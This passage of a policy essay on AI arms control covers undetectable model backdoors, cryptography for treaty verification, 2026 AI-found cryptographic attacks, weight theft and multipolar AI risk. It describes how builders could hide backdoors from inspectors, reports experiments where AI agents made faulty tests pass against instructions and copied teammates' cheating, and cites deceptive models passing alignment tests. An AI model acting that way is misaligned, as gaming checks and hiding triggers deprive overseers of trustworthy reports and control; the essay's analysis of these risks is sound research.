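The proof for inspectors who see only answers is easier to follow. The back door opens only if the input carries a valid digital signature, and only the builder has the key that makes one. An inspector who found such an input would therefore have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

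The result about inspectors who see everything is more worrying for arms control. The builder can use an agreed training method on agreed data and cheat only in choosing the random numbers used in training. An inspector who repeated the training with the recorded numbers would get the same weights and see nothing wrong. Rivals could prevent this trick by generating the random numbers together.

Today's large models are very different from the networks in that proof. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks and language models, but their method relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to more modern designs,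 including transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deep networks that would stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power.

Some later work is more encouraging for inspectors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that back doors planted by corrupting the training data don't have this kind of protection. In 2025, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that for some simple mathematical tasks, one can remove a back door without first detecting it.

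Nobody can prove that a frontier model has no back door, though no one has shown that a builder could practically hide one from an inspector who has the model's weights. A state therefore shouldn't let a rival's model control its weapons or power grid. An AI system that judges both sides' confidential training records is also risky, because the side that built it could give it a back door and hide the trigger in its own records. The two sides could each supply a judge and accept the records only if both judges cleared them.

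### What secrecy can hide

The encryption that protects trade secrets can also hide a forbidden project. If a company trains a banned model inside secure enclaves, even the owner of the data centre may not know what the chips are doing, although power use and chip records may still reveal the project. AI systems could also communicate in secret to make deals that harm people.

Public contracts can also help a group exploit an outsider. In earlier work on blockchain fees, Landis and Schwartzbach found that users could use contracts to collude, benefiting all of them at the expense of the operator who processed their payments. Two AI powers could similarly bind themselves to act together against a third.

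Banning encryption would be a poor remedy because it would expose model weights to thieves and rivals. A treaty could instead allow secret work only on chips with hardware-enabled guarantees, if the chips can resist tampering by their owners.

### Agreements that nobody can undo

Kokotajlo once resolved to be "updateless", which roughly means following the policy he would have chosen before learning the facts of his situation. He later wrote that he was glad he couldn't bind himself. AI powers may be able to bind themselves, and their circumstances could change quickly.

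Suppose the powers permanently limit each training run to 10²⁶ calculations. At the lower of the rates Barnett cites, the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year. After five years, the limit would allow models that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁸ calculations when the powers signed. Nobody could amend the agreement to lower the limit, so it would by then permit much of what it was supposed to prevent.

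Shorter agreements are easier to correct but worth less to a state in decline. In the earlier bargaining example, such a state kept the peace in return for a permanent one-third share of the later prize. If the promise lasted ten years and the state got nothing afterwards, it would need about 51% of the prize in each of those years. With a five-year promise it would need 81%, and with a three-year promise even the whole prize would not be enough.

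The powers could make a long-term agreement that they can cancel only if both sign. This would let them correct a mistake that hurt both of them. But if the agreement had come to favour one side, that side could refuse to sign or demand large concessions in return.

A signatory might also disappear because a government falls or an AI system loses its key. If the agreement then lapses, a power that wants to escape it could destroy its own key. If the agreement continues, the other power has to keep honouring it even though nobody can cancel it.

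## What happens if AI breaks the codes and computers that agreements rely on?

Powers that bind themselves permanently also lock in the cryptography they chose, unless they plan to replace it. They have reason to do so, because in 2026 AI systems began finding weaknesses in codes that human experts had studied for years.

### What AI broke in 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so better software can't remove them. The companies told the US government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect America's post-quantum standards, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary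 computers. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the research also did not break RSA-2048, a standard for online finance.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true because replacing cryptography takes years, so a threat can be significant even if it is not immediate.

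Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was calmer. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He still thought Britain's existing targets were enough, which are 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. They may be more worried, or two companies may simply be able to move faster than a country.

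For rival powers, the secrecy matters as much as the flaws. The US government now knows which algorithms are weak, but China may not. If a treaty relied on one of the weak algorithms, American agencies might be able to forge evidence that Chinese inspectors would accept, and China could not rule this out.

Google DeepMind's November results on RSA are better documented. RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is hard. To make forgery harder, RSA software normally adds fixed data, called padding, to whatever it signs. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that DeepMind's AI agents showed that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Their attack on 1,024-bit keys improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600. They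 also found a way to factor many keys together, which makes each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor. Most systems have abandoned keys of that size, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the forgery takes about four billion requests to the device that holds the key. A website would probably notice that many requests. But a state that owned a treaty chip could send them in private, and at 1,000 requests a second the forgery would take only 46 days. No sensible treaty would use 1,024-bit RSA, but any chip that signs reports should limit how many signatures it makes.

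On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems, which underlie the main post-quantum standards. It beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, but in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky says even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the standards at their lowest security levels.

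The most damaging attack came in July, against HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Mythos also improved the best attacks on AES, the most common cipher for stored data, by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. HAWK was not in use, so nobody lost any secrets. But its failure shows that two years of expert review is weak evidence of safety when AI can find an attack at such a low cost.

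### Why nobody can prove that a code is safe

RSA encryption relies on factoring large numbers being hard. Nobody has proved that it is, but cryptographers trust RSA because many people have tried to break it and failed. Most other codes also rely on problems that only seem hard. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick solution. If P equals NP, anyone who can quickly check a guessed key can in principle find the key quickly too. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to make codes safe, because it would show only that some cases are hard, while secure encryption requires almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

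A mathematical breakthrough may also have no practical effect, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a hypothetical factoring method whose number of steps is the tenth power of the key's length. Theorists would call that fast, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years to break a 2,048-bit key. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a real case from 25 November, when Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic. If the proof is correct, it improves on the guarantee of factoring speed that mathematicians have relied on since 1992. But methods already in use seem to run about that fast, so RSA would be no weaker.

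Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, thinks all public-key cryptography is at risk, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. Public-key methods let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Scholze judges that breaking them is no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which AI did in November. This is an opinion about difficulty, and it assumes that a break exists. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions two bad outcomes: AI could undermine every hard problem, or people might turn out to live in "Minicrypt". That is the theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which public-key encryption does not work but hashes, signatures and shared-key ciphers do, so rivals would still have some of their tools.

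### What each tool rests on

| Tool | What it rests on | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | A sound hash function | None known |
| Zero-knowledge proofs based on elliptic curves | The difficulty of reversing a calculation on a curve | Unclear, since the companies have not named the weak algorithms |
| Zero-knowledge proofs based on hashes | A sound hash function | None known |
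| Homomorphic encryption | Lattice problems | Less long-term confidence in the fastest schemes |
| Multi-party computation among many powers | Enough honest parties and private channels | None, if the channels are safe |
| Multi-party computation between two powers | Usually a public-key assumption | Depends on the assumption |

Hash commitments are the safest of these, but careless users can still give their secrets away. On 30 November, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi published the hash, or fingerprint, of the title of Anthropic's unreleased paper so that he could later prove he had seen it. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that within an hour someone else had posted a title with the same fingerprint. The title was guessable, so finding it did not require breaking the hash function. A state that committed to its number of chips would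 have the same problem, since a rival could try every number up to ten million in seconds. Adding a long random number before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

Zero-knowledge proofs based on elliptic curves can be only a few hundred bytes long, which suits a chip that has to send many of them, but a large quantum computer could forge them. Hash-based proofs should survive quantum computers but usually take up tens of kilobytes or more. The extra size is a minor drawback for an agreement between states.

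Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, has fewer alternatives. Lattice encryption in effect hides a secret in a large set of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. With 1,024 unknowns, an unstructured scheme needs a table of about a million numbers, while a structured one can generate its table from just 1,024 numbers. Anthropic's attack exploits that structure. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, thinks the attack affects efficient homomorphic schemes such as BFV and CKKS, but not the very slow GSW. He wants researchers to find different mathematics as a backup. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Rivals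 with time to spare could therefore use the slow schemes for small calculations.

Some forms of multi-party computation do not depend on any problem being hard to solve. In the earlier chip-counting example, no amount of computing power would let C find A's number from the parts C holds. But C could find it by reading the messages that A and B send each other. To protect those messages, the powers could exchange secret keys on disks carried by diplomats. If some parties may send false messages, the classic protocols need more than two thirds of the parties to be honest, so a group of seven powers could include at most two cheats. With only two powers, most calculations cannot be protected this way, so the United States and China would have to rely on an unproved assumption or bring in other countries.

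### Exposed secrets and false proofs

When encryption fails, it exposes past messages as well as future ones. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no new algorithm can protect what they have copied. If a state needs five years to replace its encryption, and its secrets must stay safe for another ten, then it has already started too late if the break comes within 15 years. The harm depends on how long the secret stays sensitive. A model that a rival copied in encrypted form in 2027 may be worth little by 2032, but an inspector's test questions about biological weapons would still be dangerous.

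If soundness fails, by contrast, someone can prove a false statement, so nobody can trust new proofs, but proofs from before the break remain good. The failure also need not reveal any secrets. Schneier's *New Attack Against RSA* describes an attack that forges signatures without recovering the secret key.

Designers can partly choose whether a break would expose secrets or allow cheating. If each commitment matches only one possible record, its owner can never switch records, but a rival with unlimited computing power could try every record until one matched. If each commitment could match many records, a rival learns nothing from it, but an owner with unlimited computing power could find a false record that fits. No commitment can be perfectly secure against both attacks. A treaty should usually protect secrecy more strongly, because states can replace a broken proof system but can't make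 a leaked secret private again.

To guard against false proofs, the powers could require two proofs of every important claim, based on different mathematics. If each system has an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if both proofs contain the same secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is almost 10%. For encryption, the powers should therefore put one layer inside another, so that an attacker has to break both. The two systems may not fail independently, since an AI that can break systems based on one kind of mathematics may be good at breaking others.

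Signed records can still be trusted after the signature algorithm is broken if there is proof that they existed before the break. Suppose a developer signs a training record in 2028 and immediately gives its rivals a fingerprint of it. If someone breaks the signature algorithm in 2030, the rivals can still trust that record, because the fingerprint proves it existed in 2028. They should reject a record dated 2028 that first appears in 2031. This only works if the rivals know roughly when the break happened. OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to withhold the exact dates of their discoveries may be sensible for security, but it would leave treaty partners unsure which signatures to doubt.

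### How to replace a broken algorithm

The most useful precaution is to make algorithms replaceable, which is hardest to do in chips. The NSA warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its own basic software may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). It advises buyers to leave spare processing power and memory for later changes, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A chip that a treaty relies on might have to be scrapped if it has no room for a larger algorithm.

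If chips accept rule updates signed by several states, anyone who can forge those signatures can issue their own rules. The update signatures should therefore rest on the safest cryptographic assumption available. Stern (2026) shows that the NSA approves hash-based signatures for software updates, though it accepts lattice-based schemes for general use.

Somebody must also decide when an algorithm has failed. A power that finds a flaw may keep quiet and exploit it, while one that wants to escape inspections may claim to have found a flaw when it hasn't. An honest power could prove its claim without revealing its method by forging a signature on a random message that its rival chose. This doesn't work for attacks that are still too slow to run. Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that anyone can test a full attack like the one on HAWK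 by running it, but human experts often have to check subtler improvements. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers formed in November, advises on how to disclose breaks and could be a model for a neutral panel. One of its members, Chris Peikert, wants AI companies to report failed attacks too, which would help negotiators choose algorithms that had withstood serious attacks by AI.

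A power that waits for proof of a break before it starts replacing vulnerable systems will be late. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives post-quantum migration deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest. If a break came before replacement was complete, powers could rely on inspectors and physical measurements in the meantime, provided the treaty already gave them access.

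### Who gains from stolen weights

A rival that can break into computers may not need to break any codes. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that, in an authorised test, Anthropic's Mythos got into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA has made no official statement, so the evidence is second-hand. If his account is even roughly right, few AI laboratories can be confident that they could protect their weights against a state.

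Stealing AI models makes powers more equal. A state four months behind catches up immediately if it copies the leader's best model, although with a fifth of the leader's compute it can run only a fifth as many copies. It will fall behind again unless it can improve the model itself or steal the next one. If every lead were easy to steal, winning the race would be worth less, and a state that was falling behind would have less reason to attack. But the leader might rush to use its advantage before another state could steal it.

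People outside any agreement can also use stolen weights, including criminals who could never afford to train a frontier model. If five powers each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 41% in the first year and 79% within three years. Nobody can recall the stolen copies. Powers that welcome theft from the leader as a way to keep the balance of power therefore risk their own safety.

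### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's work helps explain why AI could favour attackers for a while and defenders afterwards. In their models, a small army can't cover a long border, so adding troops to both sides at first helps the invader get through the gaps. Once the defender can cover the whole border, adding more troops to both sides helps the defender.

Software flaws can follow the same pattern. As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find each flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use each flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. If better AI raises *p* to 50% for both sides, that chance rises to 94%, but at 99% it falls back to 9.5%.

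The attacker's chance also depends on the number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws, *p* would have to reach 99.99% before that chance fell to 9.5%. The example also assumes that repairs are immediate and add no new flaws. In practice, hospitals and water companies may take months to install a repair, and attackers can study the repair to learn what the flaw was.

More than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could repair weaknesses that had built up for years, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Many of these companies sell AI or security services, so they gain from alarm, but some have also given defenders early access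 to their models. Anthropic gave large technology firms such access through Project Glasswing, and its models found serious flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's makers then repaired, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. The window closes when attackers get equally good models. That takes about four months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, which is far too short to repair most of the world's software.

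### Small systems that a computer can check

Defenders can also write programs with fewer flaws and limit the harm each flaw can do. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson argue for building systems from isolated parts, each with the least authority it needs for its job. On an ordinary computer, a text editor can usually read all of its user's files, so a flaw in the editor exposes them all. Under this approach, the editor could open only the file the user chose. Similarly, a program that examined a rival's training records might have access only to those records and to a channel that carries a single "yes" or "no". An attacker who took over the program could lie about the result but could not send out the records.

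Software has to keep the parts separate, and the book's main example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program can access. Researchers proved mathematically that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires. In a project for the Pentagon's research agency, professional hackers were given control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer but could not break into the parts that seL4 protected.

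The proof for the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, and that amount of work was long the best argument against formal verification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does, but many of the new ones cover much less, so the two efforts are not directly comparable. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but only if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size.

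A proof also covers only the properties that people thought to specify. A program may do exactly what its specification requires and still leak a secret through the time it takes or the power it uses. Most proofs assume that the chip works correctly, which may no longer be true if someone tampers with the hardware. And no proof about software stops an employee from taking a bribe. Rivals that wanted to use a verified program in a treaty would have to agree on every line of the specification, although a computer could then check the proof for both of them.

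AI probably favours attackers for now, because most of the world's software is old, large and slow to repair. Defenders should do better as they replace it with code that AI has checked. Treaty systems could benefit first, since they would be new and could be small. AI laboratories will find security much harder, because they need large amounts of constantly changing software and thousands of people with access to it. Rivals may therefore be able to trust the computers that check an agreement well before they can trust anyone, including themselves, to protect model weights from theft.

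## Is a world of several AI powers safer for people than a world with one?

If AI laboratories cannot protect their model weights from theft, more and more groups will control powerful AI. Some people who worry about AI would prefer a single AI power, provided it was good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the Lag-Attack-Defence model, tentatively disagree.

### The case for several

Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its aims match those of people. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that could be enough, because people could still have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. They admit that people might become casualties of long wars between AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, it could be safer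 to accept the 10% chance with a single AGI.

Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, lists dangers that a single power would bring even if its AI did exactly as it was told. The values of whoever controlled that power could become permanent. The organisation would attract ruthless people, since its leader would rule the world. One accident or successful attack there could affect everyone. The organisation would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many rivals and outsiders would. Other states might attack to stop such a power from emerging, although that danger would end once it existed.

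Duettmann also argues that concentrated power has historically led to totalitarianism. But no government has ever ruled the world, so the evidence comes from dictatorships within countries, and in a world with several AI powers, each one could be a dictatorship. A better historical argument for having several powers is that outsiders can defeat a terrible government, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany, or shelter people who escape from it.

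Several systems also give people a chance to learn from failure. If the first AGI has a serious flaw but can't take over, researchers can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. The makers of an all-powerful AGI would have to get it right the first time, which engineers rarely manage with a new technology. This is probably the best reason to prefer several powers, but it holds only if people can notice and survive the early failures.

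### How many aligned systems would be enough?

If ten AGIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten share the same flaws, either all are aligned or none is, and the chance is 10%. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely would estimate the chance at about 38%.

However, one aligned AGI may not be enough. The table shows the chance of having enough aligned AGIs for each number that might be needed.

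| Aligned AGIs needed, out of ten independent ones | If each is 10% likely to be aligned | If each is 90% likely to be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | Over 99.99% |
| At least three | 7% | Over 99.99% |
| More than half | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 35% |
| For comparison: a single AGI, or ten with the same flaws | 10% | 90% |

If each AGI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, ten AGIs are safer than one only if one or two aligned ones are enough to protect people. If the chance is 90%, ten are safer even if protecting people takes an aligned majority. But if a single hostile AGI could destroy everyone, however many others opposed it, every additional AGI would increase the danger.

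Shared flaws can therefore be safer than independent ones. If people need most of the AGIs on their side and each AGI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, ten identical systems are far safer than ten independent ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a variety of designs makes it harder for one AGI to defeat the rest, but also harder to align them all by the same method. They add that more AGI projects would make humanity less likely to decide against building such systems at all.

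### Do AI systems fail independently?

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of companies or model families may overstate how varied a group of models is.

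*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures exaggerate the problem of shared mistakes, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Programming is a better test. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

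Two models could share such mistakes and still have different aims. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents break an explicit rule and whether others then do the same, which is closer to a question of alignment. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was cheating. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

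Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

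These figures show how quickly agents can stop acting independently. If ten agents each cheat 7% of the time, there is a 52% chance that at least one will cheat. If the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the other nine agents, at least eight of them will probably cheat too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

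Almost all these agents were copies of one model, so the results are better evidence about one power's AI workforce than about rival powers. The differences between models are more encouraging. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test. AI systems from several developers would therefore have some protection against a flaw like this one. Nobody knows whether dangerous aims would spread the way cheating on a programming test does.

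### Could one aligned AI among ten protect anyone?

Vaid's results suggest that an honest minority can help if it acts early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them. After one warning only 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. But in another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

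A warning works only if those who hear it care about the rule. If the other nine AGIs had aims that conflicted with people's, the aligned one would need power of its own. If it owned a tenth of the world's resources and the others respected its property, people could live very well, because a tenth of a much larger economy could be more than all of today's.

If the other AI powers did not respect an aligned AGI's property, it would need allies. Small states have often survived because their large neighbours distrusted each other. But Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland among themselves, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) explores another possibility, that AI systems could enforce good treatment of people on one another, much as people punish those who harm their group. An aligned AGI might refuse to trade with any system that harmed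 people, but a boycott by one system in ten would do the others little harm. One aligned AGI could therefore protect people against nine hostile ones only if defence were much easier than attack.

### Competition that nobody controls

Even AI systems that obey their owners could produce results that no owner wants. In a multipolar trap, competition pushes each party to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off. The AI race could be one example. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes another, which he calls the production web:

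1. Companies start using AI to manage staff and negotiate deals. Those that keep human managers are slower and lose business.
2. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can make everything they need.
3. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm.
4. Countries with strict regulations fall behind those with looser ones, so they loosen theirs.
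5. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with their own survival. By then they depend on the companies, whose facilities are too well defended to shut down.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In other versions of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate too. The ending is the same, so Critch doubts that fixing one company or one AI system would prevent it.

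The strongest reply is that the story depends on an unstated assumption that the AI is misaligned. A system that really served its shareholders would notice that they were running out of food and spend the company's money on growing more. This objection is good against the last step but weaker against the earlier ones. A board might tell its AI to stop consulting it because meetings slow the company down. Every board might regret this, but a board that was alone in still holding meetings would fall too far behind its competitors. If each of 100 such decisions left people with 99% of the influence they had just before it, they would end up with about 37% of their original influence. They could regain some of what they lost, but only if they noticed in time and the companies still needed them.

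Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters, and it would need fewer of them as soldiers and officials. Companies could use their new wealth to lobby against attempts to slow the change. Culture could also become more dangerous, because AI systems could keep a ruinous ideology going without any human followers. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

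People might not notice their loss of control until late. If the economy grew a hundredfold while their share of income fell from 60% to 1%, their total income would still rise by two thirds, although they would control very little of what the economy does. If their share fell to 0.1%, their income would drop by five sixths. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment.

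People could try to prevent both by buying shares in AI companies or voting for redistribution while their votes still count. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such accounts for assuming that technology keeps advancing while people lose influence. Mass protests or a collapse in consumer demand might interrupt that progress.

Gradual disempowerment is also only partly an argument against several powers, because a single power with AI workers and AI soldiers wouldn't need people either. Competition adds to the risk by putting pressure on powers to stop supporting people even when they want to continue.

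The size of that pressure depends on how much of its output a power spends on people. Suppose two powers start equal and grow in proportion to the share of output they reinvest. One spends nothing on people and the other spends 1% of its output on them. By the time the first has doubled in size ten times, the second is only 7% smaller. But if the second spent 70%, roughly the share of US output that goes to consumer spending today, it would have doubled only three times and would be 1/128 the size of the first. Supporting people at a given level takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows, so it slows a power most in the early years. An agreement among the powers to protect people's share would be most useful then, but that is also when each has the strongest reason to break it.

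### Selection for AI systems that ignore people

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes a similar argument about the AI systems themselves. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

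How fast this happens depends on how long a generation lasts. If 1% of AI systems are selfish and their numbers grow 1% faster per generation than the others, they become the majority after about 460 generations. That is 15 months if a generation takes a day, but 230 years if it takes six months. Developers can change an agent's instructions much faster than they can train a new model, so selection might act on instructions long before it affects models much. Developers can also copy software without errors, so an AI's aims need not drift from copy to copy as genes do.

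A deeper objection is that people do the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that wild animals must compete to survive and reproduce, whereas people choose AI systems for being useful. This favours submissive, flattering AI over AI that wants to dominate. The objection is strong while people make the choices, but it weakens as AI systems take over hiring, purchasing and the design of their successors.

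*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this change mathematically. The alignment people build into AI systems can erode once people no longer choose which systems to deploy, unless they keep offering benefits that favour aligned systems. The model also shows that selection cannot produce a type of AI that nobody has introduced. Rivals could therefore gain a lot by agreeing never to build the most ruthless designs, but a single defector could introduce them.

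People can also choose the wrong models while they are still in charge. In most cases in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), deceptive models that scored well on alignment tests but had little real value came to dominate the population. Better evaluators and tests that adapted to the models prevented this only when combined. A single power could make the same mistake, but it could stop deploying new models while it improved its tests, whereas rivals could do that only by agreement.

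### Home-made weapons and automatic wars

Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a weapon as powerful as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. He calls the idea that the urn contains a black ball the vulnerable world hypothesis. AI could help scientists invent such a technology and help everyone else use it. If five governments each had a 0.1% chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it is about 0.5%. With 1,000 groups, it would be about 63%. Bostrom thinks that surviving such a technology might require extremely effective policing and global governance, and a singleton could provide both.

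However, the number of people who can make the weapon depends on how well AI powers guard their most dangerous models, as well as on how many powers there are. Five powers could each guard theirs, while a careless singleton might sell access to anyone. But all five would have to be careful, and each could win customers or allies by being a little less so. A singleton, though, could also stop every opposition movement if it watched people closely enough to stop every home-made weapon.

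War could kill people whether or not they had chosen a side. In what Critch calls a flash war, two countries use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one system destroys both countries. Putting people in charge of the final decision does not help if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Critch also describes a slower war in which both sides reluctantly build more and more killer robots until nobody is left.

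AI powers would have good reasons to avoid such wars, and reading one another's code might help AI systems do so. But peace among AI powers would protect people only if its terms included protections for them.

### What people could still bargain with

Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* offers the most developed vision of peace on good terms. People and AI systems would deal with one another only by consent, and none would be big enough to dominate. Each could benefit from the others' skills without sharing their aims, so nobody would have to work out how to give AI the right values. An AI that sought ever more resources would be harmless if it could get them only through trade. Because every participant would be small compared with the whole, each would have an interest in defending the rules that let it trade with all the others.

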